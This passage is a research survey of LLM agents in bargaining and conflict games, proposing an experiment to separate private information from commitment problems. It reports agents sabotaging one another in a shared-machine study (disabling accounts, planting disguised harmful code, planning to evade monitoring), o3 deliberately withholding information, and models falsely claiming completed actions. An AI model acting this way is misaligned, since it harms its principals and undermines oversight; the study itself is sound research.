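An agent can also fail to keep a promise that it has no reason to break. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied cases where an agent promises to act later but nothing in its tools or software can carry out the promise. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it makes an empty commitment if it promises to send a reminder tomorrow.

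The researchers gave models 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar help. Without any tools, four small open models made an empty promise or claimed to have done something they had not in 45.9 per cent of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent, and usually explained what it could not do. The automatic checker flagged too many responses as failures, but the small models' corrected rate is still at least 31.5 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol's low rate is less certain because it judged its own replies.

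Having the right tool did not fully solve the problem. When the small models could schedule reminders, they still failed to use the scheduler for 7.6 per cent of the promises that depended on it. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies:

| Remedy | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with scheduler | Change in needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what the agent can do | −20.9 points | −0.1 | +1.9 |
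| Instruct it to use the tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking replies worked best, but it only replaces a false promise with an honest answer. It doesn't schedule the reminder.

These requests came from users rather than rivals in a negotiation, but the same failure could ruin a settlement. Suppose A sincerely promises to pay B next year but will not have access to the account by then. B loses as much as if A had lied. But B can protect itself more easily than it could against a lie, because it can check A's tools and permissions before relying on the promise and cannot check A's honesty in the same way.

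B may also have to worry that someone else will tell A to drop its promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, even someone they did not owe it to. Smaller models made the opposite mistake and kept promises after the person they owed had released them.

### Honest agents that doubt each other

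B can rely on A's promise only if it can predict how honest A will be in the game they are playing, and A's average record across other games can mislead B. Across the six games in *When Agents Lie*, Claude Opus 4.6 kept about 67 per cent of its announcements on average. If A were that reliable in the two-stage game and promised 5, B would be right to wait. But if A behaved as Claude did in the Volunteer's Dilemma, it would keep only 38 per cent of its promises, and B would get about 2.5 on average by waiting, less than the 3 it could get by fighting. The models did not play the two-stage game, so this is only an illustration.

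Two honest, peaceful sides may still fight if neither is sure the other will hold back. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, analyse a game in which a normal player likes mutual restraint best, unlike in Chupilkin's game, where attacking alone is best. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1, attacking alone 0.5, mutual attack 0, and holding back while the other attacks −2. If p is the chance that the other side will hold back, restraint is worth p − 2(1 − p) and attacking is worth 0.5p, so restraint is better only if p is above 0.8. If two such players each put that chance at 70 per cent, both will attack and get 0, even though both would have held back if reassured.

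Cheap talk does not help in this model, for the same reason as in Fearon's. A reassurance that requires a sacrifice can help if the sacrifice is large enough to discourage some dangerous players from imitating it and small enough that peaceful ones will sometimes make it. However, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite earlier work by the economists Baliga and Sjöström showing that cheap talk can prevent most arms races if very few players would arm no matter what.

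There is some evidence that current models are more honest than they are trusting. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told two copies of a model that one of them had just defected against the other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each could apologise before choosing its next action. GPT-5.5 almost always apologised for its own defection and then cooperated 96 per cent of the time, but its partner cooperated only 66 per cent of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 99 and 46 per cent. The partners may have doubted the apology or retaliated for the defection.

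Other apologies were unreliable. When Mistral Large 3 had no information about earlier rounds, both copies apologised in all 30 games that followed a defection by the other player, and then defected every time.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty. After defecting alone, GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents that offered this compensation usually went on to cooperate with their partners, who cooperated too, while Claude and Mistral agents did not. The GPT-5.5 and Gemini results fit the idea that accepting a penalty is more convincing than words. But the agents chose whether to offer compensation, so the experiment can't show that the compensation persuaded their partners.

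## Failures that neither private information nor commitment explains

If a court enforced A's promise, B would not need to trust A. If both sides also knew everything about each other's strength and costs, neither of Fearon's two causes could make them fight. If the two agents still fought, there would have to be another cause.

### What remains when both causes are gone

In the dispute over a prize worth 100, war is worth 50 to A and 25 to B. Both know these numbers, and a court will enforce any contract that both sign. Suppose the proposed contract gives 60 to A and 40 to B. If B signs, A gets 60 by signing and 50 by refusing. If A signs, B gets 40 by signing and 25 by refusing. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to sign, and the court ensures that neither can gain by reneging later.

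Two rational sides that care only about these payoffs thus always have a peaceful outcome available. If two sides fight anyway, at least one of them reasoned badly or cares about something else, or both reasoned well but misjudged what the other would do.

The argument works only if both sides know each other's limits as well as the rules, and the court enforces lotteries and side-payments as well as divisions. Otherwise a throne that only one candidate can occupy might cause a war that looks like a new kind of failure but is really a commitment problem.

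Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* makes a more general version of this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Clifton relies on a 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues about players who know all the payoffs, can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, and can draw lots together. For such players, any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium.

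Fearon assumed that rational sides would find an outcome they both preferred to fighting if one existed. Clifton does not assume this, and so adds miscoordination to the list of causes of conflict. Clifton's essay is part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022). Its list covers only rational agents, so it excludes bargaining mistakes, but current LLM agents make many of them.

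### Poor bargaining

*LLM Rationalis?* uses a house sale in which any price from $225,000 to $235,000 suits both sides. People usually settled at about $230,000. Four small OpenAI models, each playing both buyer and seller in 100 negotiations, settled at median prices between $225,000 and $228,500, so the buyer got most of the gain.

The researchers then told one side that it was in a strong or a weak position. A strong seller had plenty of interest from buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak one wanted to sell during a recession "come what may". The table shows the median prices in thousands of dollars.

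| Situation | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini settled at the same price in all four situations, and o4-mini's desperate sellers got $8,700 more than its confident ones. Only GPT-4.1 mini's buyers paid less when they were strong.

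The instructions may explain some of this. They changed the story but left both sides' limits unchanged, and waiting carried no penalty, so theory does not predict how far the price should have moved. They also gave buyers a target price of $225,000, and most buyers opened there. No people played these versions, so there is no human result for comparison.

The study reports prices rather than breakdowns in bargaining, and even a lopsided price is a settlement. Poor judgement does more damage in the ultimatum game, where one side proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The game then ends, so neither side has a promise to break. A responder that cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer that knows this should offer almost nothing. People typically offer a little over 40 per cent of the sum.

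In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models what share they would offer and, separately, the smallest share they would accept. The amounts to be split ranged from $10 to $10,000.

| Model | Average share offered (%) | Average minimum accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
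| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

On average, each model offers more than the minimum it would accept, so two copies of the same model would usually settle. But GPT-5 mini's average offer is below the average minimum of every other model in the table. Araujo and Uhlig did not pair different models with each other. If they had, GPT-5 mini, the proposer closest to the textbook ideal, might often have ended up with nothing because the other model rejected its offer.

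They also estimated how much of the best possible payoff each proposer gave up, assuming that a person would reject any offer below 25 per cent of the money and that an AI responder would have the same minimum as the proposer's own model. The larger Llama model, playing for itself, gave up 96 per cent because it offered nearly everything, though its offers would at least have produced a settlement. GPT-5 mini gave up the same percentage when it advised a person on what to offer an AI, because its offers were slightly too low and any offer below the minimum counted as a total loss. Its offers and the assumed minimum both averaged only about 1 per cent of the money, so it would have lost the whole prize over a tiny fraction of it.

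The models' stated reasons include plain mistakes. Some recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although this game is played only once. Others called the game zero-sum, although a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. Mistral advised one person to keep $1 and give away $9 because the other side would then be likely to accept. Its reasoning left out the money lost by giving away too much.

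An experimenter can check for poor reasoning by telling the agent the bargaining range and what it would earn from each choice. If the agent then settles, it had probably been miscalculating. If it still turns down a profitable offer that it cannot improve, it may care about something besides its earnings, such as fairness.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

The two sides in the ultimatum game compete for the same money. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed that source of conflict. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed who had each piece. An agent could send a piece at no cost and keep its own copy, and all the agents had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

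The best policy is to ask for everything you need, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks on average. The eight LLMs completed between 5.8 and 78.9 per cent of that total.

To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program made all the requests, an agent that still did badly must have failed to send information. When a program answered all the requests, any shortfall had to come from the agent failing to ask or to submit. The table shows results for five of the models as percentages of the best possible total.

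| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking or submitting. OpenAI's o3 was good at asking and submitting but did not share readily. It did nearly perfectly when it did not need information from other copies of itself, and very badly when it did.

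o3's written reasoning suggests that this was deliberate. In 39.3 per cent of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in theirs. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". It treated a shared project as a negotiation, although it had nothing to gain by holding out for a better deal.

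Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as uncooperative, but that diagnosis is less convincing. When nothing was automated, o3-mini answered 94.6 per cent of requests, and automating the requests cut its output by two-thirds. Unwillingness alone should not make an agent less helpful when others ask more thoroughly. The extra requests may have overwhelmed it.

Paying o3 $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece it sent nearly tripled its output, but only to about half of the maximum. Spelling out the best policy raised its output by 83 per cent without any payment, so some of the problem may have been that o3 did not realise that cooperating meant answering requests.

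The title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less rests mainly on the comparison between o3 and o3-mini. Across all eight models, the researchers found almost no correlation between general ability and performance, but eight models are too few to rule out a correlation.

### Incompatible demands

Two agents that reason well and want to settle can still fight if each expects the other to give way. Suppose A and B know everything about each other, a court will enforce any agreement, and each must make one final demand without seeing the other's. A can demand 70 or 55, and B can demand 45 or 30. If the demands total 100 or less, each gets its demand and they split anything left over equally. If the demands total more than 100, they fight, and A gets 50 and B gets 25.

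| | B demands 45 | B demands 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 70 | War: A 50, B 25 | A 70, B 30 |
| A demands 55 | A 55, B 45 | A 62.5, B 37.5 |

Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to make either demand. Demanding 70 is then worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 to A, and demanding 55 is worth 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 62.5 = 58.75. A therefore demands 70. If B is equally unsure about A, it demands 45 by the same reasoning, and they go to war. Any of the other three outcomes would have been better for both.

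Each side makes the high demand if it thinks the other is less than 60 per cent likely to do the same. At exactly 60 per cent, both demands have the same expected value, so each side can rationally choose at random, making the high demand 60 per cent of the time. If both do this, each is right about the other's odds, but they still both make the high demand, and so fight, 36 per cent of the time.

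This partly answers Powell's doubts about coordination failure, because it gives a reason why the two sides would end up fighting. There are two good settlements, each side prefers a different one, and they have no way to know which to expect. Better enforcement doesn't help, and it can do harm if each side binds itself to a demand before learning what the other has done.

The clearest evidence from LLMs comes from a market that Erdogan and colleagues studied. The Claude agents in it knew every buyer's and seller's price limit but still named prices that did not meet.

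Copies of the same model may be especially prone to miscoordination when one of them has to give way, because they tend to act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their own branch of the shared code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million jobs. Incentives could also explain the flood, since each agent may have gained by asking more often than the others, and nothing enforced a limit.

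A mediator without enforcement power could reveal whether miscoordination is causing the fights. Suppose it publicly suggests that A get 60 and B get 40, but both remain free to demand any amount. If A expects B to ask for 40, A does best by asking for 60. The suggestion gives no information about either side's strength and binds neither side, so if it prevents fights, the two sides probably lacked only a shared expectation. But LLMs may follow almost any suggestion. To test for this, the mediator should sometimes propose a split outside the bargaining range, which a rational agent would ignore.

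### Agents that want to fight

So far A and B have cared only about their own payoffs. Clifton considers agents with "conflict-prone preferences", including spite, which makes an agent value its rival's losses.

Suppose A values each point B loses as much as a point of its own, so it judges outcomes by its own payoff minus B's. War, which gives A 50 and B 25, is then worth 25 to A. A settlement that gives A a share x of the 100 points is worth x − (100 − x), so A prefers it to war only if x is above 62.5. Without spite, A would accept anything above 50. B will still give up as much as 75, so A's spite halves the bargaining range, from 25 points to 12.5.

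If B is equally spiteful, it will not let A have more than 62.5, and the range of acceptable settlements shrinks to a single point. War causes the same material losses, but each side now counts the other's loss as its own gain. There is therefore no settlement that both agents prefer to fighting, although their principals would have preferred to settle. Clifton thinks preferences this extreme are unlikely, but milder ones also narrow the range and make a breakdown from any other cause more likely.

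Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers select agents for getting higher payoffs than their opponents, rather than for getting high payoffs, an agent can succeed by giving up some of its own payoff to reduce a rival's by more. A simple test for spite is to let an agent give up some of its payoff to reduce another agent's when this has no other effect.

A preference that appears only in certain stories is harder to recognise. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated the dispute over Greenland, which the United States has sought to acquire from Denmark. Eight models took the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, four of which counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave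 an alliance.

In the English-language games, players escalated 10.7 per cent of the time in the basic version, 10.9 per cent when the text emphasised international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, and 28.6 per cent when it emphasised possible American coercion. All eight models became more aggressive in the coercion version, some much more than others. On a score that combines escalation with lying and breaking norms, Kimi K2.6 rose from 0.065 to 0.248 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.061 to 0.077.

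A story about coercion gives the players a reason to expect it, and Denmark may sensibly prepare for that pressure. The results therefore don't show that the story made models favor conflict. The overall rates combine all six roles, so they can't show whether the United States became more aggressive or the others reacted to a greater threat.

Adl and Williams tried to infer the models' preferences from their choices, estimating how much weight each model gave to its own gain, reciprocity, equality, norms and consistency. Their theory predicted that a model would cooperate if it gave enough weight to reciprocity and equality relative to gain. All eight models met that condition, including Kimi K2.6, which escalated most.

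Of the 3,615 games in the archive, 1,160 appear to be mock runs, in which a stand-in program supplied the moves instead of an LLM. These include 317 of the 2,572 English games behind the main results. The published rates count them, though the effect of the coercion story may well hold without them. Another finding is more doubtful. Adl and Williams report 58 games in which the United States won concessions peacefully, but 49 of these were in Danish or Chinese, and they could not confirm that any game in either language was real.

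A cleaner test of framing would change the story but keep the payoffs, information and enforcement the same. The agent would play against a program whose moves it knew in advance, so the story could not change what it expected its opponent to do. If it still fought more often after reading about coercion, the framing would be the cause.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic set up a conflict based on something it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model shared a machine, and each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

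The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work and assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose. In fact, the others were also following orders. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly searched for rival programs and shut them down, and planted harmful code that appeared to belong to someone else. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust program as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring software would ignore it.

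In many runs, the conflict ended when one agent locked the others out of the machine. In some, all but one agent gave up. In others, the agents worked out that their orders conflicted, apologised in notes left with the code, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to decide. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of their runs, sometimes after one agent had won by force and then reversed its actions. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or lasted the full four hours.

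In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the losers gave up their own versions although nothing forced them to. The agent writing in Rust had pushed for measures that looked neutral but would probably favour Rust. Even so, the contest worked much like the lottery for a throne. Only one language could win, but all three agents were better off competing on agreed terms than sabotaging the machine.

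The agents in Anthropic's experiment lacked both information and enforcement, so the experiment does not isolate one cause of the fighting. Private information in Fearon's sense does not explain the fighting well, because the agents had little reason to hide their orders, and explaining those orders helped end it. A commitment problem is possible, because any agent could have broken a truce, but Mythos 5 agents almost always reached a truce without enforcement.

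Poor bargaining explains these failures best. It began when the agents mistook conflicting orders for hostility and retaliated instead of asking. All the models faced the same rules and lacked the same information, so the large differences in how their conflicts ended must come mainly from the models themselves. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, saying that they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

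An experimenter could test this explanation by telling all three agents about each other's orders at the start. If the sabotage stopped, the agents had been fighting over a misunderstanding. If it continued, the experimenter could also prevent them from interfering with each other's work until all three had agreed on a language. If an agent still blocked every agreement, including a fair lottery or a human decision, neither ignorance nor a lack of enforcement would explain its behavior.

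## An experiment that would separate the causes in AI agents

An experiment can separate private information from the commitment problem as causes of fighting by varying information and enforcement independently, as Quek did with people. No published study appears to have done this with LLM agents whose relative power shifts. Chupilkin lists private information, shifting power and institutions that enforce commitments as future extensions.

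### The closest existing tests

The closest thing to a test of the commitment problem is a business game. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a unit for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The unit is worth nothing to anyone else, so once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing for the unit. The seller's own spending therefore shifts power to the buyer, who cannot promise not to exploit it. Both sides know all the payoffs.

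Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. When a contract let the buyer purchase at $15,000 and ruled out any other sale, the sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games. They never did so in the 864 games where the buyer could name its own price, even when a contract also gave it the right to buy at $15,000. In an earlier experiment with people, 90.9 per cent of pairs invested under the binding contract, but so did 67.2 per cent when the buyer could ignore the contract price and 41.5 per cent with no contract. Enforcement therefore affected these models' choices more than people's. But neither side has private information in this game, and a seller that distrusts the buyer can keep its money but cannot attack.

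Other studies also vary only part of what is needed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares binding contracts with promises that a player can break. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) puts GPT-5.1 agents in markets where sellers always know more than customers. One-off markets mostly broke down unless the rules made sellers liable or the sellers cared about the total gain.

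*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) changed what the agents knew instead. Two agents bought supplies for their own projects from a shared pool, and both earned nothing if together they ordered more than it held. Showing each agent the other's projects cut these failures from 12.3 to 8.1 per cent of rounds. But agents abandoned agreements almost as often, in 13.8 per cent of rounds compared with 14.8, according to an AI judge. Nothing enforced the agreements in either version, so the study cannot show how much enforcement would have helped.

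### Eight versions of one game

A suitable game could have two stages, like Quek's. A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and in the first stage each would win a war with probability 0.5. War reduces A's payoff by 10 and B's by either 5 or 35, with equal probability. Fighting in the first stage is therefore worth 40 to A, and either 45 or 15 to B. A makes a demand in each stage, and only B can start a war.

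The experiment varies three features of this game. Power either stays equal or shifts toward A, in which case A would win a second-stage war with probability 0.95 and B could gain nothing by fighting then. A computer either holds A to its first demand or lets A change it. Either both sides know B's cost of war or only B does. These make eight versions, twice as many as in Quek's main experiment, where power always shifted.

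Each side also earns a 1-point bonus for reaching the second stage. Without this bonus, a B whose strength did not change would score the same whether it fought immediately or later, so its choice would be uninformative. The calculations below omit the bonus because it does not affect any prediction.

These payoffs avoid two weaknesses of the human experiments. First, B's cost varies, so an A that demands too much will sometimes meet a B that fights. Second, the better choice is clearly better. If A does not know B's cost, a safe demand of 55 earns it 55, while a demand of 85 earns it 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 40 = 62.5 on average. If power shifts and nothing binds A, B gets 45 or 15, depending on its cost, by fighting at once and nothing by waiting.

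### What each cause predicts

The table shows how often, in per cent, rational agents would fight if only private information caused wars, if only the commitment problem did, and if both did.

| Power | A's first demand | B's cost | Private information only | Commitment problem only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Binding | Public | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady | Binding | Private | 50 | 0 | 50 |
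| Steady | Not binding | Public | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady | Not binding | Private | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Shifting | Binding | Public | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifting | Binding | Private | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Shifting | Not binding | Public | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Shifting | Not binding | Private | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Private information leads to war in half the games because A demands 85 and a low-cost B refuses. The commitment problem leads to war whatever B's cost, because A will take everything once it is stronger. Hiding B's cost raises the rate of war by 50 points in three of the four comparisons. It has no effect in the fourth, where power shifts and A's demand is not binding, because every B already fights. The effects of the two causes are therefore not additive. A researcher who ran only the two versions in the fourth comparison would wrongly conclude that private information does not cause war.

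Rational agents never fight in three of the versions, so any war in those versions must have another cause, such as bad arithmetic, spite or a refusal to accept an unequal split. The two versions with public costs and a binding demand measure these causes most directly.

Suppose that, with public costs, agents fight in these percentages of games:

| | Binding demand | Demand not binding |
|---|---|---|
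| Steady power | 10 | 15 |
| Shifting power | 10 | 70 |

The remaining causes account for wars in about 10 per cent of games. Removing enforcement raises the war rate by 60 percentage points when power shifts, but also by 5 points when power is steady, where rational agents would not need enforcement. The 5-point increase may occur because the word "binding" reassures B, or because the extra decision gives A another chance to make a mistake. Subtracting it leaves 55 points as the best estimate of the commitment effect. This is only an estimate, because an agent that would have fought out of spite might also have had a good reason to distrust A.

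To test for private information, the researchers should also look at what A demanded. If a low-cost B fights over a demand of 85, A took a reasonable risk that failed. If B fights over a demand of 55, hidden costs cannot explain the war, because that demand leaves either kind of B at least as much as it could get by fighting.

Hiding information can also make agents careless. Erdogan and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 agents their own limit in every negotiation. When the agents knew only the possible range of the other side's limit, they tried to accept a price worse than no deal in 8.9 per cent of negotiations. They never did so when they knew the other side's limit exactly. To separate such errors from rational risk-taking, researchers could replace A with a program that always makes the best demand. Any additional wars when an LLM plays A would then be due to how the LLM plays.

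A similar change can show whether the remaining wars come from poor reasoning. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a Qwen model play three representatives who voted on a plan. A single no vote gave every group its fallback payoff. The proposer had all the payoffs, but only 6 of 60 games ended in an agreement that benefited everyone. When Ali also gave it the number of groups that would gain from each plan, the number of such agreements rose to 31. The proposer could have worked out those counts itself, so it had been failing to use information it already had. The equivalent in the game with A and B would be to state the bargaining range.

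### Why B fights when nothing binds A

A large commitment effect would show that enforcement matters, but not whether B fights because it expects A to renege. To find out, researchers could replace A with one of two programs and truthfully tell B how that program behaves. One always keeps its first offer, and the other always takes everything in the second stage. If B fights only the second program, it is fighting because it expects the program to renege. If B also fights the first, even though that program offers B more than war would, B has some other reason to fight.

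The program could also keep its promise with a stated probability. Suppose fighting costs B 35 and leaves it with 15, while the program promises B 50 but leaves B nothing if the promise is broken. B should wait if the program is at least 30 per cent reliable. B is too suspicious if it fights when the program is 60 per cent reliable, and too trusting if it waits when the program is 10 per cent reliable.

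In games between two LLMs, researchers can ask B how likely A is to keep its offer. Yao and colleagues asked each buyer in the hold-up game how likely the seller was to adapt the unit. The average answer was 0.99 under the binding contract and at most 0.05 under every other arrangement, so the buyers correctly predicted which rules would make the seller invest. But asking about reneging could make B consider a risk it would otherwise have ignored, so researchers should ask in only half of the games and check whether B fights more often in those.

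If B fights at once, nobody finds out whether A would have kept its promise. Researchers could tell a copy of A that B accepted and ask for its final demand. Yao and colleagues had a similar problem: when a seller didn't adapt a unit, they couldn't observe what the buyer would have paid for it. They asked new buyer agents, who offered at most $1,000 for an adapted unit worth $22,000 to them. Buyers who continued their own earlier conversation sometimes offered more, though far too little on average to repay the seller. The copy of A should therefore continue from A's own conversation, since A may be more likely to keep a promise it made itself.

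The last addition tests whether agents respond to the size of the shift as the theory predicts. It uses Abbink and colleagues' game, in which the rising side can pay the declining side up to 10 tokens before it becomes stronger. The declining side has a 0.8 probability of winning a first-stage war over 20 tokens. If war costs it 4 tokens, fighting is worth 0.8 × 20 − 4 = 12, which is more than the rising side can pay, so the theory predicts war. If war costs it 7, fighting is worth only 9, and the theory predicts peace. Abbink and colleagues did not try these two costs.

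People and machines may fight less when war is expensive even if they have never thought about commitment. The researchers should therefore repeat both versions with a binding offer of 10 tokens at once and 3 later. A rational agent would always accept, because the total of 13 is more than it would get by fighting at either cost. If the higher cost reduces the rate of war as much with the binding offer as without it, the agents are only reacting to the cost. Testing costs of 4, 5, 7 and 8 would also help, because the theory predicts that the rate of war will drop suddenly between 5 and 7 and stay the same elsewhere.

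### How many games the experiment needs

The number of games depends mostly on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of reporting one when there is none. If the true rates of war in two versions are p₁ and p₂, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

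independent games. To tell 20 per cent from 59 per cent, this is 7.85 × 0.402 / 0.152, or about 21. To tell 39 per cent from 49 per cent takes about 380. Small differences are expensive because the gap is squared.

Researchers need more games to detect an interaction, such as private information mattering more under one rule than another. They have to compare two differences, and each of the four rates adds some chance variation. If all four rates are close to 45 per cent, detecting a 10-point interaction takes about 780 games in each version.

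These figures assume that every game provides new evidence, but repeated runs of one prompt do not. Claude Sonnet's 20 peaceful games in Chupilkin's baseline, for example, all used the same instructions. Another 1,000 runs would show more precisely how Claude Sonnet responds to those instructions, but not how it responds to slightly different ones. Chupilkin estimates that a third agent raises the rate of war by 16.3 points, with a standard error of 4.7, but this calculation counts all 320 games as separate observations.

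Suppose researchers run each prompt m times, and the outcomes of runs with the same prompt have a correlation of r. Then N games are worth only about

N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. If r is 0.5, 400 runs of a single prompt are worth about two independent games. Twenty prompts with 20 runs each are worth about 38, and 400 different prompts with one run each are worth the full 400.

Individual moves within a game are even less independent. Lorè and colleagues observed 344,898 opportunities for an agent to change its action, but calculated their uncertainty by resampling the 19,161 whole pairs of agents, which is the right way to treat moves that depend on each other. This does not solve the problem of shared prompts, because each model played each game in only six settings.

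The best use of a budget is therefore to write many scenarios and run each one once in all eight versions. Comparing versions within a scenario also removes the effect of differences between scenarios, such as how alarming the story is. With 380 scenarios, this takes 3,040 games per model. That is practical, since *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports 2,160 negotiations in its main experiment alone. Those covered nine models and 16 conditions, with 15 runs of each combination, which is too few to reliably detect even the difference between 20 and 59 per cent in a single model.

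Even hundreds of scenarios are not a random sample. Yao and colleagues used 96, drawn from 32 kinds of business, with two wordings and two sets of amounts. They described their counts as evidence that the result holds when the framing changes, not as independent replications, and reported no significance tests. Chupilkin makes the related point that there is no population of all possible prompts to sample from. A figure like 380 therefore supports conclusions only about scenarios like those the researchers wrote and the model they tested.

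### Models that already know the theory

The models' training data almost certainly includes Fearon's work and many textbooks that explain his argument. In Chupilkin's game with a known end, GPT-5 and Gemini cited backward induction by name. A model that recognises a story about a rising and a declining state might fight because that is the textbook answer, without working out whether it would gain by fighting.

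The remedy is to include games where the textbook answer is wrong. One is the version of Abbink's game in which war costs 7 tokens. A rival is growing stronger and nothing binds it, but the declining side should still accept 10 tokens. Yao and colleagues similarly chose contract prices at which a seller following a simple rule would adapt the unit, even though adapting would lower its profit. Of the 185 sellers who reached that decision, 184 did not adapt. When the researchers let the seller name the price, all the sellers adapted if there was no contract, and none did under the renegotiable one. Both results match the theory's predictions, so these models were evidently not following a fixed rule about contracts.

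Such tests cannot show that a model would notice the same incentives in a long negotiation where nobody had set out the rules. Yao and colleagues got nearly the same results with rules in plain language and no payoff formulas, but those rules still described the whole game.

### Suspicious agents and loaded words

An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or may play to win because it takes the task for a puzzle. Researchers can make the game look more like ordinary work, for example by having a purchasing agent submit its offers through the software it normally uses. The agents in the hold-up game made the same investment choices when they made every move through a tool call. After the game, researchers could also ask a copy of each agent whether it had suspected a test, then compare the games in which the answer was yes with those in which it was no. The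 comparison fails if the agent is suspicious every time, and an agent's denial may be false.

War stories can also change more than the balance of power. One scenario in Payne's simulation has a rising power and a declining one, but it also includes a warning to the declining state that "appearing weak will accelerate your decline". If that state attacks, the cause could be the shift in power or the warning. In the experiment proposed here, a shift in power should therefore change only the stated odds of winning.

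The same payoffs should also appear in several stories, such as a border dispute, a supply contract and a game with neutral labels. Lorè and colleagues did this with six stories, including ones about business and international relations. Messages made agents play more steadily in 71 of 96 comparisons but less steadily in five, all with stories about social life or teams. An experiment with only one of those stories could have reached the opposite conclusion.

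Researchers should count refusals separately, since an agent that declines to answer has not agreed to a settlement. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, would not answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in a board game. Averaging results over several stories does not show how often agents would fight in a particular real dispute, where the wording may be as loaded as in Payne's scenarios.

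### Reasons that may not be the real ones

An agent's explanation may not reflect why it made its choice, so the experiment should rely on what agents do when the facts change. If B writes that it fought because A would renege, the researchers can replace A with a program that B knows will keep its word and run the same scenario again. If B still fights, its stated reason was at best incomplete. Asking for reasons might also change the choice, but Yao and colleagues found the same pattern of investment when agents gave only their actions.

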